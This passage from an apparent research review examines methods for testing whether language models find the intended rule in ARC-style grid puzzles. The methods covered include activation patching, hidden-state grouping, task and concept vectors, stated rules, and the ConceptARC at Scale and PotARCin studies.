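With 200 pairs of prompts, the search through Llama's heads takes about a million passes. The prompts in Yang and colleagues' study are 17 tokens long. An ARC prompt with three solved pairs and a test grid, all ten by ten, has about 770 tokens even without separators between the cells, so each pass would take very roughly 45 times as much computation. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the patches at once. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends it for finding promising candidates, which the researcher then checks with real patches. The check is important because the estimates, like gradient saliency, assume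 small changes.

These experiments need little equipment when the model is small. Wessel ran the Gemma 2-2B experiments on a laptop, while Yang and colleagues needed two large data-centre GPUs for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Access is a harder limit than equipment. Outside researchers can't patch, compute gradients for or read attention weights from models that companies offer only through an interface, which include those with the highest ARC scores. Minegishi and colleagues could therefore study GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 only through their answers. Erasure requires less access, but the interface must still report probabilities.

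Patching also takes more preparation. A researcher can make a saliency map for any prompt, including one that the model gets wrong, but patching usually needs a matched pair of prompts that the model answers correctly. Most ARC puzzles don't come with a matched prompt. If the same heads work on many puzzles, the researcher has to search for them only once and can then read just their attention on new puzzles. The mixed results on word analogies suggest checking whether the same heads work separately for each kind of rule.

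## Evidence from hidden states, stated rules and new test grids

Researchers have also looked for the rule in ARC-style tasks without tracing answers to particular cells or attention heads. They have given models more test grids with the same rule, compared hidden states across many tasks, and asked models to state the rule. The results suggest that a model can often solve one test grid without having a rule that works on others, and that a hidden state can contain the right information without determining the answer.

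### Ten test grids instead of one

ConceptARC (Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues, 2023) is a set of simple ARC-style tasks on 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "count". For *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues wrote a program that generates new tasks of this kind. Each task combines a layout (what the grid contains), a selector (which objects change) and an action (what happens to them). For example, the layout might be a hollow rectangle with small markers inside and around it, the selector might be "the markers inside", and the action might be "turn green".

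The researchers generated 1,600 tasks, 100 per concept, each with three solved examples and ten test grids. They reviewed every task by hand and corrected the 6.2% in which the rule was inconsistent or the examples left it ambiguous. They tested eight open models, all of which reasoned in writing before answering.

The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, answered 63.48% of the test grids correctly. It solved at least one grid in 93.21% of tasks but all ten in only 23.17%, so in about 70% of tasks it got some grids right and others wrong. If it had either found each rule completely or missed it completely, it would have solved all ten grids in about 63% of tasks and none in the rest. If its chance of success had been the same for every grid and independent of the other grids, it would have solved all ten in only about 1% of tasks ($0.6348^{10}$). The actual figure is between these two, so a correct answer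 to one grid is some evidence that the model found the complete rule but does not prove it. When Qwen got a randomly chosen grid right, the chance that it solved all ten grids of that task was 23.17/63.48, or about 37%.

Some of the failures are probably slips in drawing the grids. A model that has found the rule but makes an error in 5% of grids would get all ten right in only about 60% of tasks. A few tasks may also be unfair despite the review, although in 68.88% of all tasks every test grid was solved by at least one model.

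Scores varied a lot by concept. Qwen solved 83% of grids in tasks about the centre of something, but only 40% in those about order, 36% in those about same and different, and 33% in those about counting. The eight models averaged 54.39% on the original ConceptARC and 31.18% on the new tasks. The new tasks may be harder, or the models may have seen the old ones in training, as they have been public since 2023.

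Mondorf and colleagues also trained VARC, the small vision transformer whose attention maps Hu and colleagues showed, on the new tasks. It solved all ten test grids in 2% of tasks with three examples per task and in 58.3% with 24 examples, the latter far more than Qwen. More examples rule out more wrong rules, but they also give an initially untrained network more practice at drawing grids, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from finding the rule.

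### Hidden states after the third example

Wrong answers don't reveal what a model had worked out before it went wrong. Mondorf and colleagues therefore also recorded hidden states at the closing bracket of the third example's output grid. By that point the model has read all the examples but has not written any reasoning. For each task $t$ they made eight prompts, each with different examples of the same rule, and averaged the hidden states at each layer $l$:

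$$h_t^{(l)}=\frac18\sum_{v=1}^{8}h_{t,v}^{(l)}$$

They then subtracted the average over all tasks, which removes whatever every ARC prompt has in common.

To measure how a model groups tasks, they took a task $i$, another task $j$ with the same label and a third task $k$ with a different label. The separation score is the probability that $i$ is closer to $j$ than to $k$:

$$P\big(d(h_i,h_j)<d(h_i,h_k)\big)$$

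Here $d$ is the cosine distance, which depends on the directions of two vectors but not their lengths. A score of 50% means the label is unrelated to the grouping. The table shows the scores for layer 39 of Qwen3.5-27B, where separation by action was highest, and for the vector that VARC learns for each task.

| Tasks labelled by | Qwen3.5-27B (%) | VARC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 73.4 | 86.2 |
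| Concept | 64.5 | 70.8 |
| Layout | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| Selector | 57.7 | 54.8 |

Tasks grouped mainly by layout in Qwen's early layers and mainly by action in its later layers. In the later layers, two tasks that both move an object tended to be close together, even if one was about containers and the other about order.

Tasks with the same action may also look alike, which could produce this result without any understanding of the action. To check, the researchers compared only tasks with the same type of layout and similar grid sizes, colours and numbers of changed cells. Under the strictest matching, the peak fell only from 73.4% to 71.6%, while the visual features alone scored about 60%. Qwen's hidden states therefore contain information about the action that these features don't capture. The features may have missed some visual similarities, so a copy of Qwen with random weights would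 also be a useful baseline.

This is better evidence about internal rules than an attention map of one puzzle, since it covers 1,600 tasks and could easily have come out differently. But an action is a much broader category than a rule. "Two to the right" and "slide to the right edge" both move an object, so their hidden states could be close together even though the rules give different answers. Each average also combines eight prompts, with 24 examples in total, while the model has to solve each task from three examples. The evidence is also correlational, as Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest shifting a task's hidden state towards another group to see whether the model then performs that group's operation.

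### Vectors that carry a task

Researchers have already done similar experiments with word tasks. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) introduced task vectors in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. The researcher gives a model a prompt such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", records the hidden state at the last arrow, and inserts this vector into a prompt without examples, such as "fast →". If the model writes "slow", the vector has carried the task over. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successful if the model does about as well with the vector as with the examples, and better than with neither. How these vectors form and what they encode is still poorly understood, according to *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025).

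Eric Todd and colleagues built a related kind of vector, called a function vector, from attention heads. They used activation patching to find the heads with the most influence on the answer, then added up those heads' average outputs. The vector also works in prompts without examples, but this doesn't establish that it represents the concept "opposite".

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, found that function vectors depend heavily on question format. In two Llama-3.1 models, the vector for opposites in multiple-choice questions was more similar to the vectors for other multiple-choice tasks than to the vector for opposites in open questions. They then searched for attention heads whose outputs were similar whenever the concept was the same, whatever the format or language, and added up the outputs of the best three to make a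 concept vector. Concept vectors for the same concept had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions.

The concept vector was sometimes right when the model's answer was wrong. A model can therefore encode the kind of task in its hidden states and still fail to solve it, which may be one reason Qwen only partly solved many grid tasks.

The results for "previous" and "next" are more discouraging, and they matter more for grids. In one task, the model saw a row such as ". a c . * b . d" and had to name the letter before the star, which is c. No head consistently grouped such tasks by concept. The best correlation between a head's outputs and the concepts was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for concepts such as "opposite". Llama-3.1-70B still got 62% of these tasks right, and 98% when the question was about a familiar list such as the days of the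 week.

The model did much worse on letter puzzles, in which abc becomes abd and it has to change ghi in the same way. Its accuracy was 35% with the normal alphabet, 10% with a slightly shuffled one and zero with a heavily shuffled one. Opiełka and colleagues think the model lacks a general idea of "next" that it could apply to a new order. Their method finds only linear patterns, so it might have missed a nonlinear representation of that idea. The models are also old, and the way Qwen groups tasks that move objects suggests that newer models may represent spatial operations more generally.

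A later paper from the same group shows why a concept can be present in the hidden states without producing the answer. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) ranked the attention heads of four models by their effect on the answer and, separately, by how consistently they represented seven concepts across formats. In every model, the two top-five lists had no heads in common, and the two top-20 lists shared at most four.

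Both kinds of vector could change the model's output. The researchers mixed examples of opposites with examples of French translation and asked Llama-3.1-70B to continue after "salty". The function vector for opposites raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points when it came from English open questions, but mostly made the model write an opening bracket when it came from multiple-choice questions. The concept vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points from either format, but concept vectors had little effect when the prompt contained no examples. So the most abstract representation of a task seems to play only a supporting role. Minegishi and colleagues chose relational heads by their effect on the answer, so those heads may not be the ones that represent relations most abstractly.

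### Hidden states that mirror a grid

A dispute about a different kind of grid shows how easy it is to read too much into hidden states. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed 16 unrelated words at random on a 4×4 grid. Llama-3.1-8B saw only a long random walk over the grid, not the grid itself. Each word in the walk was a horizontal or vertical neighbour of the one before, and the model had to predict a valid next word.

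The researchers averaged the recent hidden states for each word and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. After enough of the walk, the 16 points formed a recognisable grid. To measure this, they added up the squared distances between neighbours:

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. This sum reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model had inferred the structure of the grid and that this allowed it to make valid predictions.

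A reply to the paper offers a simpler explanation. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it. If "bird" came after "apple" earlier in the walk, it must be a neighbour of "apple", so copying it always gives a valid answer, even if the model has no representation of the grid.

Copying could also explain the picture. Induction heads rely on other heads that add information about the previous word to the current position. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so the average hidden state for a word becomes roughly

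$$h_i\approx x_i+\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}x_j$$

where $x_i$ is the word's own vector and $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours. Suppose the original vectors all have length 1 and are unrelated, with a cosine similarity of zero. For words well inside a large grid, one round of mixing gives neighbours a similarity of 0.4, diagonal neighbours 0.1, words two steps apart in a straight line 0.05, and more distant words zero. Similarity now falls with distance on the grid, although nothing has computed a map of it.

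Experiments on the same Llama model support this account. Switching off the heads that pass on the previous word disrupted both accuracy and the grid pattern. Switching off the induction heads lowered accuracy but left the pattern in place, so the pattern was not enough for good predictions.

Park and colleagues had already considered whether copying could explain their result. They calculated how quickly accuracy would rise if the model could reproduce a word's neighbours after seeing it once or twice. Llama's accuracy didn't match that curve, rising slowly at first and then quickly. But this only rules out perfect copying, and real induction heads may need more repetitions. In a preliminary test, they also changed the hidden states along the main directions of the plot, which affected the model's predictions. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*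 (2026) adds a condition designed to detect copying and concludes that the model doesn't rely on copying alone. The dispute is not fully settled, but copying probably explains much of the original result.

Whatever produces the pattern, models make little use of it in other tasks. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave four open models the same kind of walk, followed by several examples of a rule such as "go to the word two cells down". This resembles a grid task, except that the model must work out the grid from the walk. The models got about 40% right on 4×4 grids. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead, some models exceeded 75%, so inferring the rule from the examples wasn't the main difficulty. The same words' hidden states also reflected the grid less well in the examples than in the walk. Leading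 reasoning models did somewhat better, but not reliably.

Reading a saliency map carries the same risk as reading the plot of the 16 words. The researcher already knows the right structure and can see it in the picture even if the model doesn't use it.

### Stated rules

Ye and colleagues asked models which example had helped most, but researchers can also ask for the rule itself. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) had three models solve the original ConceptARC tasks, which have 480 test grids in total, and state the rule along with each answer. They sorted the stated rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that didn't fit. On a sample of 192 rules, pairs of annotators agreed 85% of the time on average.

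In one task, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead took the colours that occurred least often, sorted them by their code numbers and chose the one with the second-smallest number. This rule fitted the examples and gave the right grid, but it would fail if someone renumbered the colours, even though a person would still see the same puzzle.

The table gives percentages for models that reasoned at medium effort and could run Python code. The third column adds up intended rules from both right and wrong answers.

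| Model and input | Correct grids | Intended rule stated | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6 | 57 | 27 |
| o3, images | 29.2 | 40 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0 | 57 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9 | 14 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4 | 46 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8 | 24 | 21 |

With text input, o3's share of correct grids was 20 percentage points higher than Claude's, but the two models stated the intended rule about equally often. About half of o3's lead came from grids it got right while stating an unintended or wrong rule. The other half came from Claude more often stating the intended rule but getting the grid wrong. With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misjudged the size of the grid or the position of an object, so scoring only the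 grids understated how well they found rules.

People solved 73% of the grids, and about 7% of their correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. The comparison favours people somewhat, because for 19% of their correct answers the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. They also saw the grids as pictures, so they had no code numbers to exploit.

A model can solve several new grids with an unintended rule. In a task about stacked shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the least dense one, meaning the one that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This rule worked on the examples and would have worked on all the test grids in the set, but it would fail on a grid where the bottom shape was not the least dense.

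A stated rule may also differ from whatever produced the answer. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule matched the grid that came with it, and it did in 92% to 98% of cases, including wrong answers. This makes it less likely that the rules were unrelated to the answers, but the rule and the grid could both come from earlier reasoning that neither fully reflects. The rules also varied between runs, so a single stated rule describes one attempt rather than a settled property of the model. When the researchers ran 48 of the test cases three times, the stated rule fell into the same category every time in only about 55% of cases.

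### One rule used in five ways

Newer models show a similar gap, though its size depends on how one measures it. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave five models the examples from a task and asked them to use the rule in five ways:

- write a program that carries it out
- judge whether each of five new pairs follows it
- invent a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
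- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

They used the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 50 new tasks they wrote themselves. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed.

| Model | Public: test grid | Public: program | Public: all five uses | New: test grid | New: program | New: all five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 46.6 | 31 | 14 | 6 |
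| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 79.2 | 58.2 | 45 | 12 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 66.8 | 37.6 | 64 | 25 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 64.5 | 38.6 | 17 | 10 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 56.6 | 20.6 | 24 | 6 | 1 |

Some of the large drop from one test grid to all five uses is expected, because passing five tests is harder than passing one, even for a model that has found the rule. If GPT-5.4's results on the five uses had been unrelated, it would have passed all five on 34% of the public tasks, but it passed all five on a larger share.

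The programs are more informative because a computer carries out a rule without slips, and the researchers ran each program on about 300 grids for the public tasks. On those tasks, most models wrote a correct program nearly as often as they solved the test grid. On the new tasks, they wrote correct programs much less often than they solved the test grid. Even if every correct program was for a task whose test grid the model also solved, only 25% to 59% of the correct grids would have come with a correct program.

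The models may have trained on the public tasks, so the new tasks are probably a better test of how the models handle an unfamiliar rule. But 85% of the failed programs on the new tasks ran and returned at least one wrong grid, which could result from either a wrong rule or a programming error.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell also conclude that models frequently contradict rules they have correctly written down. When a model's program was correct but its answer in another part of the study was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1% of the time on the public tasks. This low agreement was almost guaranteed, because a correct program has to disagree with a wrong answer unless the program is right only on the task's own grids. A more useful measure is how often models with a correct program made mistakes at all. According to the paper's counts, they misjudged between 3% (GPT-5.4) and 17% (MiniMax M2.5) of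 the new pairs, so the inconsistencies are real but not the norm.

Repeated tests suggest that many of the mistakes are slips in applying rules that the model can express in full. The researchers took 20 public tasks on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five parts and tested it on ten new versions of each. It failed at least once on 15 of the 20 tasks, but all 20 of its original programs stayed correct, even on up to 10,000 further grids.

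The models had most trouble rejecting wrong pairs that people had made, accepting between 47% and 71% of them on the new tasks. People's mistakes often follow a related but wrong reading of the rule, so these pairs test whether a model can distinguish the rule from close alternatives. Most of the models ran at low reasoning effort, and stronger models have come out since, so current ones would probably score higher.

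### What each method can test

These methods mainly address two of the four claims about understanding: that the model represents the rule internally and that it can apply the rule to new grids.

| Method | What it can test | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Several new test grids | Whether the model applies the rule to new grids | Rival rules that give the same answers, and the difference between a slip and a wrong rule |
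| A program written by the model | Whether the model can express a rule that works on many grids | Rules that the model can follow but not program |
| A stated rule | Which rule the model can describe | Whether that rule produced the answer |
| Grouping of hidden states | Whether the model holds information about the type of rule | The exact rule, and whether the answer depends on it |
| Inserting a task or function vector | Whether an internal vector can make the model do the task | Whether the vector represents the rule or also the format |

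Even if a model passes every behavioural test in the table, the results don't show whether particular cells influenced its answers or whether it compared each input with its output.

Tests on new grids also depend on which grids are chosen, because a generator may produce ten similar ones that don't distinguish the intended rule from a shortcut. Even the examples in the sliding-block puzzle fit a second rule. All three example blocks have two cells, so the rule could be "move right by as many cells as the block has", which would move the single 6 by only one cell. "Two to the right" is simpler, but a model that moved the 6 by one cell would still have found a rule that fits every example.

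The next table shows where each rule would put a new block in a grid with five columns.

| New test block | Two to the right | To the right edge | By the number of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell in column 1 | Column 3 | Column 5 | Column 2 |
| One cell in column 3 | Column 5 | Column 5 | Column 4 |
| Two stacked cells in column 1 | Column 3 | Column 5 | Column 3 |
| Three stacked cells in column 2 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 5 |

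Only the single cell in column 1 separates all three rules. A researcher who tested only two-cell blocks could collect any number of correct answers without learning whether the model counts cells. Repeating the single-cell test in column 1 with different rows and colours would show which rule the model follows and how often it departs from it.
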